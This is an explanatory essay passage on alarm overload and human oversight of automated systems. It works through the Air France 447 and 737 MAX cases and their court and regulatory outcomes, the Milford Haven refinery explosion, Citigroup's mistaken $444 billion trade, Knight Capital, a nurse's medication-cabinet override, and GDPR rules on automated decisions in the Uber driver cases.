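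The stall warning also had a serious design flaw. The computers rejected angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots, and the warning could not sound without a valid reading. Deep in the stall, the measured speed fell below that limit and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot flying the aircraft lowered the nose, as he should have, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. On at least two occasions he reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped again.

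The investigators considered the aircraft "doubtless" past saving by that stage, so the flaw may have mattered less than it appears to. But the same rule had already cut short the first warning. Just after the autopilot disconnected, the iced probes briefly gave speeds below 60 knots, and a warning that should have lasted several seconds ended after two or three. A longer warning might have helped while the aircraft was still flying normally, although the crew did not respond to 54 seconds of it later.

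Other crews had reacted in similar ways, which makes it harder to blame the two co-pilots alone. The BEA looked at earlier flights that had lost their speed readings in cruise and found that almost every crew who heard the stall warning thought it irrelevant. None had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. Those flights landed safely because nobody had pulled the nose up and held it there. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities took the safe landings as a sign that they had the risk under control.

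In 2012, the Air France 447 investigators listed mostly the pilots' actions and omissions as causes. They explained these partly by problems in design and training, including the lack of a clear display of the speed problem and of any practice in manual flying at high altitude. The investigators recommended that European regulators study a dedicated warning for this kind of failure. The NTSB later noted that the response to that recommendation had been rated only "partially adequate".

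### 2023: negligence without a certain link

The criminal case took 17 years. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, an appeal court revived it in 2021, and Airbus and Air France stood trial in Paris in 2022. The court acquitted both on 17 April 2023.

The trial judge, Sylvie Daunis, found negligence. According to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023), she held that Airbus should have ordered airlines to replace the type of probe involved in earlier incidents, and should have combined the airlines' reports and seen a pattern. She also criticised the cockpit display for giving the pilots less detail than the aircraft was automatically sending to engineers on the ground. Firstpost's *France* adds that the court accused Airbus of "withholding information" from airlines. The court faulted Air France for how it had informed its pilots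 about the earlier incidents.

The prosecution failed on causation. "A probable causal link isn't sufficient to characterize an offense," Daunis said. She still held both companies responsible for the damage under civil law, which prompted a lawyer for the families to complain that they were "responsible, but not guilty".

The acquittal was no surprise, because prosecutors had recommended against a conviction (Lec'hvien, 2023, *French court acquits Air France, Airbus over 2009 Rio-Paris crash*). But the general prosecutor's office appealed ten days after the verdict. At the end of the second trial, in November 2025, prosecutors asked for convictions and the maximum fine.

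### 2026: six faults, and an "indirect but certain" cause

The Paris court of appeal found four faults by Airbus and two by Air France, according to its short published summary of reasons, *Les fautes retenues*.

| Company | Fault | What the court thought would have been different |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Its choice of what the ECAM displayed | A general message about the origin of the failure, in its first seconds, would have let the crew react properly |
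| Airbus | No stall-recovery procedure before the accident | The crew could have recovered, since experts thought this still possible at 35,000 feet |
| Airbus | Underrating the failure as "major" | A "hazardous" rating would have allowed regulators to order changes and ground the aircraft |
| Airbus | Not informing airlines | Airlines could have chosen better training and prepared for the known risk of icing |
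| Air France | Missing or unsuitable training | The crew would have known how to deal with iced probes and what follows from them |
| Air France | Not learning from its own crews' incidents in 2008 and 2009 | Pilots would have had the information they needed |

All six faults concern what the people supervising the aircraft knew, had practised or could see in front of them, or the safety rating that might have led someone to improve those things. None is that Airbus built a bad probe, and the probes on this aircraft exceeded the certification standards of the time.

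The judges dated Airbus's duty to address the display problem from the first incidents in which all three probes failed, and did not expect it to have foreseen the problem when it designed the A330. After those incidents, they considered that a message explaining the origin of the failure would have been "judicious" and that leaving it out was negligent. Under this demanding standard, a cockpit display that was acceptable when regulators certified it can become inadequate once it is clear from in-service reports that crews don't understand it.

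According to the recorder data, the co-pilot flying Air France 447 set maximum thrust and held the nose up. The BEA noted that his approach resembled the one recommended for low altitudes, and that the flight director may have prompted a pitch angle of about 12.5 degrees, which also appears in the stall-warning procedure for take-off. He may have been following the wrong procedure from memory. A single recovery procedure for every altitude, starting with lowering the nose, would have removed that source of confusion.

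The judges found, in nearly the same words for each fault, that it had contributed in an "indirect but certain" way to the situation that made the deaths possible. When a fault causes a death only indirectly, French criminal law is stricter with companies than with individuals. An individual is guilty only if the fault was deliberate or especially serious, but a company can be guilty because of ordinary negligence committed on its behalf. The prosecutors in Arizona had no comparable rule to use against Uber.

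Airbus had argued that the pilots' errors broke the chain of causation and were therefore the sole cause of the crash. The Cour d'appel de Paris rejected this outright, writing that an examination of the case file did not support the argument. According to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), the court held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible". That seems inconsistent with an "indirect" cause, unless the judges regarded the pilots' errors as results of the companies' faults rather than as a separate cause. The summary suggests they did, since it describes Air France's failures as having prevented the pilots from reacting as they should.

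According to the court's list of key points, each company received the maximum fine of €225,000 and must also pay the costs of the proceedings (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). Each fine is less than €1,000 per death, far smaller than the punitive damages in *Benavides*, so the French judgment matters for reasons other than the money.

### Whether "certain" is the right word

Both courts found negligence but disagreed over causation, perhaps partly because they required certainty about different things. The appeal court's test required certainty only that a worse display added to the confusion in which the crew lost control. That is much easier to establish than whether the crew would have recovered with a better display, which nobody can be sure of.

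The evidence for the display fault is fairly strong even on the harder question. The crew read the screen for an explanation and came away more confused. A message naming the cause would have reached them in the first seconds, before the stall. The evidence for the stall-recovery fault is weaker, because a pilot has to recognise a stall before applying the recovery procedure, and by the investigators' account these pilots never did. The court and the investigators also appear to differ on how long the aircraft was recoverable. The judges relied on experts who thought recovery was still possible at 35,000 feet, but the BEA thought it was already too late when the captain returned, at about that height.

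Airbus has a reasonable answer to the finding that it underrated the failure, because the European regulator agreed with the rating both before and after the crash. Before the crash, the regulator had reviewed the icing incidents and decided not to make new probes compulsory. Afterwards, the regulator's test pilots tried the failure in an Airbus simulator and again rated it "major". But test pilots who expect a failure don't reliably show how a surprised crew will behave at night. The BEA concluded that the accident had not supported the rating's assumptions about how pilots would behave.

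### The companies, the union and the appeals

Air France and Airbus offered conflicting defenses. Insurance Journal's *Air France, Airbus Dispute Pilot Roles in Rio-Paris Crash* (2025) reports that Air France told the court the pilots were not to blame but denied that it had trained them badly. Its lawyer, François Saint-Pierre, said the precise cause remained a mystery, which would make a certain causal link hard to establish. Airbus, like the official investigators, questioned the crew's response and their failure to follow procedures.

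After the verdict, Airbus (2026) complained that the decision contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' arguments at those stages. It did, but by the second trial prosecutors were seeking the outcome the court reached. Air France noted that its criminal liability "had previously been ruled out twice", according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). However, an appeal court had reversed the first of those decisions, the 2019 dismissal.

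The French airline pilots' union, SNPL, was a civil party in the case and welcomed the judgment. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the union argues that the accident "cannot be reduced to an isolated human error". It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but earlier crews also disregarded the stall warning, which independently supports it.

Both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. It reviews points of law and does not rehear the evidence, so it would not reconsider whether the display confused the crew. It could rule that the appeal judges' findings do not legally establish a certain causal link. The convictions are not final while an appeal is pending.

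### The 737 MAX: one bad sensor

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX 8 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. The model had only recently entered service.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was active only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor indicated too high an angle of attack, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed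 the nose down again.

In both crashes the left-hand sensor was wrong, by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. On the Lion Air aircraft, MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The pilots countered it repeatedly, but near the end they no longer countered it fully.

The faulty sensor also triggered other alerts. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and messages correctly indicated that the airspeed readings disagreed and that the altitude readings disagreed. But none of the alerts showed the pilots that a single sensor had caused them all, or that software was moving the tail in response to that sensor.

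### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Before certification, Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS activating when it shouldn't as "major", the same rating Airbus gave the loss of airspeed readings. A rating of "hazardous" or "catastrophic" would have required stronger safeguards. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing arrived at its rating.

Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and could counter it by using the controls normally, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would trim away any heavy control forces immediately and follow the procedures they had memorised. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, allowed such assumptions. One passage treated heavy forces after a failure as lasting for no significant time, because the pilot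 would immediately act to remove them.

Boeing checked its rating with pilots in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause that movement.

| What the pilots faced | Simulator test | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommanded stabiliser movement | Yes | Yes |
| Heavier control column | Yes | Yes |
| Shaking control column | No | Yes |
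| Airspeed disagreement message | No | Yes |
| Altitude disagreement message | No | Yes |

The test therefore measured how pilots respond to one clear symptom, whereas the accident crews had to pick that symptom out from several others at low altitude, just after take-off. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions "did not adequately consider" the effect of multiple alerts on pilots' responses. It also compared the accidents with flight 447, whose crew had likewise received many alerts but no diagnosis.

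The Board made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that a failure could produce before assuming that pilots would respond promptly and correctly, and to improve the design, procedures or training where pilots might not. It also asked for better ways to test such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that help pilots identify the most urgent action.

One flight supports Boeing's view that pilots could manage the failure. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. The captain noticed the repeated trimming, used two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and completed the flight. But his response was not immediate. MCAS had activated several times before he cut the power, he restored it once and had to cut it again, and the crew worked through three checklists.

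The Ethiopian crash is harder to interpret. After the Lion Air accident, the FAA had ordered that the flight manual describe the symptoms and instruct pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian pilots discussed the switches and apparently used them, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. Judging from the flight data, someone had turned the power back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down one last time. The crew departed from the instructions, but instructions that depend on pilots holding a heavy, shaking column while other alerts are active are a weak substitute for a design that doesn't put them in that position.

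The NTSB report finds that designers whose safety case relies on a particular human response need evidence that people will respond that way in the conditions the failure creates. It does not settle how well either crew performed. The Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasised that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*.

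### The alert that most aircraft did not have

Boeing designed an "AOA DISAGREE" alert to appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. It intended the alert to be standard on every 737 MAX, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which most buyers had not chosen. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that the alert was not necessary for safe flight, and planned to correct the error in a later update.

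Boeing's judgement had some basis. The message would have added another alert to the many the pilots already faced. Lion Air's pilots also did not know that MCAS existed, so they might not have connected a faulty sensor with the plane's nose dropping.

The missing message might have helped mechanics on the ground more than pilots. After the earlier Lion Air flight, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for another system. He could not report a disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors, because the aircraft had not displayed one. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on its MAX inquiry counts at least three missed opportunities to catch the faulty sensor. An alert about the angle-of-attack sensors would have given the mechanics a much better place to start.

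### The crew-alerting law and its exemption

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, and in December 2020 Congress passed a law to reform aircraft certification, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* describes. Two of the law's provisions address the problem of multiple alerts.

The first provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, covers crew alerting. From 27 December 2022, the FAA may not certify a new type of airliner unless its alerting system distinguishes between warnings, cautions and advisories, and helps the crew prioritise their actions and respond to failures. The second provision requires manufacturers to base their designs on realistic pilot response times, supported by test data or analysis and by the scientific consensus on human factors. It addresses the Board's criticism of Boeing more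 directly than any rule about displays, but takes effect only once the FAA has issued regulations.

When the law passed, few people expected the alerting rule to affect the 737-7 and 737-10, according to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*. But certification of these two 737 MAX versions took longer than planned, and they were still awaiting it as the deadline approached. This was a problem for Boeing because, according to The Air Current, the MAX was its only contemporary airliner without a centralised alerting system.

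Boeing asked Congress for an exemption, arguing in part that a new system would confuse pilots. The union for American Airlines' pilots opposed the exemption. *Flying* reports that the union rejected the argument about confusion and said modern alerting systems reduce "startle-effect and confusion" when something fails. Boeing's concern had some basis, since pilots who move between versions of the same aircraft benefit from finding the same cockpit in each. But Congress could have kept alerts consistent by improving them across the fleet.

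In December 2022 Congress exempted any aircraft whose manufacturer had applied for certification before 27 December 2020, which covered both new versions of the MAX. In return, it required "safety enhancements" across the whole MAX family, with deadlines that run from the certification of the 737-10. The FAA certified that aircraft on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). From 20 October 2027, the agency may not issue an initial airworthiness certificate for any new MAX without the enhancements, and from 20 October 2029 nobody may operate a MAX that lacks them. The FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* explains that Boeing, as the certificate holder, must pay for the enhancements.

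Under the U.S. Code, the enhancements are a "synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system" and a means for the crew to shut off stall and overspeed alerts. "Synthetic" implies that the aircraft calculates a value from other data and can compare it with readings from its two physical sensors, although some news reports called the system a third sensor. Boeing (2026) presented the new angle-of-attack system as one of the 737-10's safety improvements when it announced the certification.

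These changes deal well with the failure that caused the two crashes. A false reading should be easier to detect, and pilots could stop the control column from shaking for the whole flight. The changes do less to reduce alarm overload in general. If some other fault sets off half a dozen alerts on a MAX, the pilots will still have to rank them with less help than the 2020 law requires for new designs.

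A centralised display does not guarantee a diagnosis. The A330 already had one, and its messages did not lead the crew of flight 447 to the iced probes. Those pilots also heard a genuine stall warning and may have dismissed it as false. A MAX crew that made the same mistake could now use the new shut-off to silence the warning altogether. The switch is safe only if pilots can tell from the synthetic reading, within seconds, which warning to believe.

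## Too many alarms: the Milford Haven refinery and the Citigroup trade

The 737 MAX pilots had to identify one problem from several simultaneous alerts. In 1994, operators at a Welsh oil refinery faced hundreds of alarms within minutes, and in 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary got 711 warnings in a single pop-up box and clicked past them. Regulators held the companies responsible in both cases. Also in 2022, a Tennessee jury that had to consider only the individual convicted a nurse who had overridden a medicine cabinet's safeguards.

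### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

Texaco and Gulf Oil jointly owned the cracking plant at the refinery near Milford Haven. On a Sunday morning, lightning started a fire in one unit and upset the others. Staff kept part of the plant running, and it exploded more than four hours later. Process Engineering's *Lightning strike leads to fines* (2000) reports that the explosion injured 26 people, destroyed the catalytic cracker and damaged property two miles away. The fires burned for two days.

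The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, traced the explosion to a column called the debutaniser, which separates butane from heavier liquids. A control valve had shut, although the control system showed it as open, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. Liquid kept flowing into the column but could not drain out. It escaped through the safety valves into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. There it filled a drum and spilled into a corroded pipe meant to carry gas. The pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and ignited.

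HSE's investigators counted 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. Two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on all of them, at a rate of one every 2.4 seconds. The priority ranking helped them little, because 87% of the alarms in the system were ranked high priority, including many that only conveyed information.

HSE also found that the control panel's graphics gave no overview of the process, so operators could look at individual pieces of equipment but could not easily see that liquid was entering the debutaniser and not leaving it. They missed that imbalance and the significance of the high level in the flare drum, which was the last clear sign that the flare pipe was about to fill with liquid.

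Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion. The valve indicator was wrong, and someone had modified the plant without assessing the consequences. HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. But an operator who distrusts one instrument needs to compare it with others, and nobody can do that while acknowledging an alarm every few seconds.

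Texaco and Gulf pleaded guilty to four charges at Swansea Crown Court and were fined almost £200,000. Process Engineering reports that HSE believed the companies had failed to ensure that their safety systems were adequate and working. The fines were small compared with the damage from the explosion, which came to about £48 million.

British health and safety law made these companies much easier to prosecute than Uber was in Arizona. An employer must protect people from risk so far as is reasonably practicable. If it has exposed them to a risk, it must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a manager had a guilty mind.

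### How many alarms a person can handle

In 1999, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems. EEMUA describes it as the leading guide to good practice worldwide. Its two best-known benchmarks are that one operator should receive an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

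The rate at Milford Haven was 25 times the higher benchmark:

275 alarms ÷ 11 minutes × 10 = 250 alarms in ten minutes

Even if the two operators had split the alarms evenly, each would still have had about 125. The comparison also favors the refinery, because the benchmark applies to the start of an upset and this one had begun hours earlier.

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) uses a similar number to define an "alarm flood", a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage. Its example is more than ten alarms in ten minutes, with the flood ending once the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Under the international standard IEC 62682, fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods should contain more than ten alarms, according to a comparison by IChemE (2021).

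Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* says that many sites with major hazards would find it challenging to meet the benchmarks. It quotes an account of an Esso plant where operators dealt with at least 300 or 400 alarms a day. One alarm every ten minutes would be 144 a day. Investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift at the plant.

To meet the benchmarks, engineers have to review each alarm, decide what the operator should do about it, and remove or downgrade those that need no response, because making alarms quieter is not enough. The guide recommends giving high priority to only about 5% of alarms, compared with 87% at Milford Haven. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that operators need time to respond before the situation gets worse, and that the system must allow for human limitations.

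HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists the British version of IEC 62682 as "relevant good practice" and EEMUA 191 as a related document. HSE generally expects a company to follow relevant good practice or do something at least as safe. EEMUA 191 is not law, so breaking one of its benchmarks is not an offence, but a company whose plant produced 250 alarms in ten minutes would have a lot to explain. A plant that met the benchmark could still lack a critical alarm.

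### From $58 million to $444 billion

Citigroup's 711 warnings all came at once and concerned a single action. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a client asked Citigroup Global Markets Limited to sell futures on a world share index. A trader tried to offset part of the resulting risk by selling $58 million of European shares as a "basket", a group of shares traded together. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the order became more than 7,600 times too large.

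The spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the order into PTE, the firm's order management system. PTE accepted either a dollar value or a quantity of index units. The trader entered 58 million in the quantity field, and each unit was worth about $7,684.

The trader then checked the size of the basket in a field that normally displayed its value. A data feed was down, and the software had replaced the missing index price with −1. Multiplying 58 million units by −1 gave −58,000,000. This looked like the expected number, so the trader clicked "Execute". Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

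| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken basket in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to CitiSmart, the trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Began to execute | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by CitiSmart while executing | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold, across 283 orders | | $1.4 billion |

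The firm sold less than 1% of what it had sent for execution, largely because the trader had chosen an algorithm that divides an order into small pieces and sells them through the day. Even so, an index of European shares excluding Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes. The trader cancelled the basket at 09:10, about 14 minutes after the selling began, and the firm lost $48 million.

### The warnings and the blocks

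PTE had two kinds of limit. A soft block produced a warning that the trader could override, while a hard block cancelled the order and could not be overridden. A soft block works only if the trader reads the warning, understands it and changes their mind. Even a trader who is distracted or certain of being right will be stopped by a hard block.

According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, 65 of the 711 warnings were for hard blocks and the other 646 were soft. Both kinds appeared in the same pop-up, which displayed 18 lines at a time. Reading them all would have taken 40 screens, but PTE didn't require the trader to scroll. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose the first.

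One soft block was meant to catch this mistake, with a $100 million threshold for the total value of a basket. The basket triggered it, but because of the missing data, it displayed only a message that the total could not be found. The PRA noted that this message was also at the bottom of the list. A trader who read every line would have learned that hundreds of individual orders were too big, but not that the basket totalled $444 billion.

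The trader had a better chance to catch the error after the override, when a second box requesting final confirmation showed the value of the remaining basket as about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK". This is the strongest evidence against the trader, since the box had one plainly absurd number and no list to scroll through. But it came straight after a box that traders were used to dismissing. After a smaller mistake on the same kind of desk in November 2020, a trader had explained that the limit warnings came up often because of problems with data and price limits.

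A hard block on the total value of a basket would have cancelled the whole order. The firm's New York desk had introduced one in May 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion, but nobody had extended it to the London firm's desk. A second hard block, which compared an order with the number of shares normally traded in a day, would also have stopped the whole order, but it applied only to orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms.

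The desk did have a hard block of $2 billion on each order within a basket. The average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. The average order would have been worth about $166,000 in the basket the trader intended. The firm later cut this limit to $250 million and extended New York's $4 billion limit on whole baskets to the London desk.

These limits are still high for a $58 million trade. A trader who mistakenly entered a $3 billion basket might get past the new hard block, because a desk that sometimes handles very large trades can't set its limits close to the size of an ordinary trade. Hard blocks are good at stopping enormous mistakes, but catching smaller ones still depends on someone reading a warning.

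### The teams that should have noticed

The firm also had staff monitoring orders after traders submitted them. The team that normally monitored orders from the firm's own desks was on leave that morning. At 08:48, eight minutes before the trade, it handed over to a desk that usually looked after clients' orders. The FCA found that the absent team was understaffed, with one post vacant for a year.

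In six seconds, CitiSmart generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders, all visibly linked to one trader. The covering desk did not escalate any of them. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market, and they phoned other desks and searched the news for the cause, although the explanation was in their own monitoring system.

A third team watched for disorderly markets using software that filtered its alerts. The filter removed 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the removed alerts covered most of the trade's value. Filtering is a normal remedy for alarm overload, but here it hid the emergency, perhaps because nobody had tested how the filter would behave in an emergency. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

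The trader found the mistake without help from any of them. At 09:07, while checking another screen, they saw a large and fast-growing position in European shares, went back to PTE and tried several times to cancel before one attempt worked.

Staff had also weakened a safeguard inside CitiSmart that suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, they raised its threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the trade. At 15%, the safeguard suspended only eight orders.

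### Why the firm paid

The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling early. The total was about £61.6 million. Neither regulator named the trader.

The FCA's main complaint was the missing limit on the value of a basket, and this complaint also shaped the size of the fine. The FCA started from £480.8 million, the revenue since May 2013 of the desks that used PTE, because New York had introduced its hard block in that month. It took 15% of this for the seriousness of the breach, then subtracted 45% to reflect factors including the firm's cooperation:

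£480.8 million × 15% × 55% × 70% = £27.8 million

In an American product liability case, the New York block would be excellent evidence of a reasonable alternative design. The firm could hardly have argued that the control was impractical, since another of its desks had been using it for nine years.

The regulators' rules require a firm's systems to prevent mistaken orders from reaching the market, so a trader's typing error cannot excuse the firm. The PRA accepted that the error was the immediate cause, but held that the firm's controls should have stopped the basket. Both regulators called the pop-up "poorly designed". In the FCA's view, a well-designed pop-up gives traders a reason to pause and review the order.

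The firm also had ample warning. In August 2020, its internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in PTE were appropriate, and warned that mistaken orders might disrupt the market. That month, the PRA wrote to firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. It also criticised this firm's controls repeatedly between 2018 and 2022. After a $2.7 million loss in 2018, the firm had recognised that its monitoring software did not rank alerts by the size of the order.

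In the firm's favour, it had fixed most of the problems its auditors and compliance staff had identified, and had kept the PRA informed. The FCA treated the breaches as negligent or inadvertent, not deliberate. This reduces the firm's blame but does little to excuse the design of the pop-up, which managers could have improved at any time by putting the total value at the top.

### Knight Capital: 97 emails that nobody had to read

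A company can also receive a useful message but make no one responsible for acting on it. Knight Capital, an American broker, installed new trading software in July 2012, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. That server still had old code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.

On 1 August, between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the affected system and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, the old code turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

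The SEC described the emails only as a potential opportunity to fix the fault. That caution seems right, because "Power Peg disabled" sounds reassuring to anyone who knows that Power Peg is supposed to be off. The main risk monitoring screen produced no automatic alerts and did not display the limits that staff were meant to enforce. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

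An engineer could fix Knight's problem by turning the emails into alarms, but turning every error message into an alarm would soon create Citigroup's problem of too many alarms. A better fix is to decide in advance which messages require a response and who must respond.

### RaDonda Vaught and the medicine cabinet

On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was anxious about a scan, and a doctor prescribed the sedative Versed. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, searched a computerised cabinet for it by typing "VE". The cabinet listed drugs by their generic names, and Versed's is midazolam, so she couldn't find it. She used the override, which gives access to drugs beyond those approved for the patient, searched again, and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing.

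Vaught clicked past warnings on the cabinet's screen. She also missed physical signs that she had the wrong drug. Versed is a liquid, but vecuronium is a powder that she had to mix, and the cap carried a warning that the vial contained a paralysing agent. She injected the drug and left Murphey, who stopped breathing and died the next day.

Vaught admitted her mistake, and the hospital dismissed her. The hospital did not report the error to the state, although the law required it to, and the medical examiner, who was not told about the vecuronium, initially recorded a natural death. Federal inspectors learned of the case from an anonymous tip. In November 2018, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, found that the hospital had failed to protect its patients. For instance, it had no adequate policy on monitoring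 patients after giving them such drugs. The agency threatened to stop Medicare payments, then accepted the hospital's plan to correct the problems.

Prosecutors charged only Vaught. On 25 March 2022, a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She received three years' probation, and had already lost her nursing licence.

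She argued in her defence that nurses overrode the cabinet every day, and that the hospital had encouraged this because new software was causing delays. A hospital witness testified that staff had resolved the technical problems weeks before Murphey's death. A state investigator told the court that the hospital bore a heavy share of the responsibility, but a criminal jury could not assign any to the hospital.

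The warnings help explain why the criminal blame fell on Vaught. The prosecutors in Nashville treated each warning she had dismissed as further evidence of how far she had departed from reasonable care, whereas the Citigroup regulators treated a warning that people habitually dismissed as evidence of a poor system. Both inferences can be correct. But a company that adds a dismissible warning may do little to prevent a mistake while making it considerably easier to convict the person who makes one.

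However, alarm overload does not fully explain what Vaught did. There were few warnings, and she held the vial in her hand. Routine overrides may explain why she ignored the screen, but they do not explain well why she failed to read the label. The verdict partly reflects this, because the jury rejected the charge of recklessness, which would have required her to know of the risk.

Many nurses objected that the prosecution would make colleagues hide their errors, which hospitals need to know about to prevent more. In 2024, Kentucky protected health workers from criminal liability for mistakes in care, except in cases of gross negligence. A prosecutor there could still try to bring a case like Vaught's under that exception.

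Citigroup could have blocked a $444 billion trade without harming anyone, but a hospital can't remove the override from its medication cabinets, because a patient in an emergency may die while a nurse waits for a pharmacist. Cabinet makers instead placed a narrower restriction on the drug search. In 2020, Omnicell introduced a search that requires five letters, and its competitor BD later did the same. A nurse looking for Versed would then have to type "VERSE", which does not match vecuronium.

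## Human review of automated decisions about people: the Uber and Ola drivers and the EU AI Act

Companies and public bodies use software to help decide whom to hire, whom to lend to and whose account to close, and often have an employee approve the result. The approval may mean little, because an employee with a queue of flagged accounts can approve them as quickly as Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 warnings with one click. In the European Union, whether the decision was lawful can depend on how much the employee contributed, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions that software makes alone.

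Article 22 of the GDPR, quoted by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that change their legal position or affect them to a similar degree. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards.

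A decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR if an employee takes a real part in it. That gives companies a reason to add a reviewer, and a reviewer who approves everything costs the least. Governments have often adopted similar rules. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policy documents and found that 20 restricted "solely" automated decisions. The paper argues that people are bad at overseeing algorithms, and that requiring them to do so can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable.

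### Uber's fraud reviewers

Four Uber drivers went to court in Amsterdam after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that software called ERAF looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its operational risk team then made the decision. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) explains that one such sign was a driver repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time.

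In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's explanation that two employees had to agree before the company closed a driver's account, and found that this was "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal asked what the reviewers had actually done and reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers.

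| What Uber told the court | What the court found missing |
|---|---|
| The risk team investigated every fraud signal by hand | An explanation of how the team influenced the outcome |
| Staff had to consider facts beyond the software's information | Evidence of the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge |
| Two employees made the final decision | Any sign that they had contacted these three drivers or heard their side |
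| Staff reviewed cases after a warning and a temporary block | Examples or numbers of drivers whose cases staff had decided after speaking to them |

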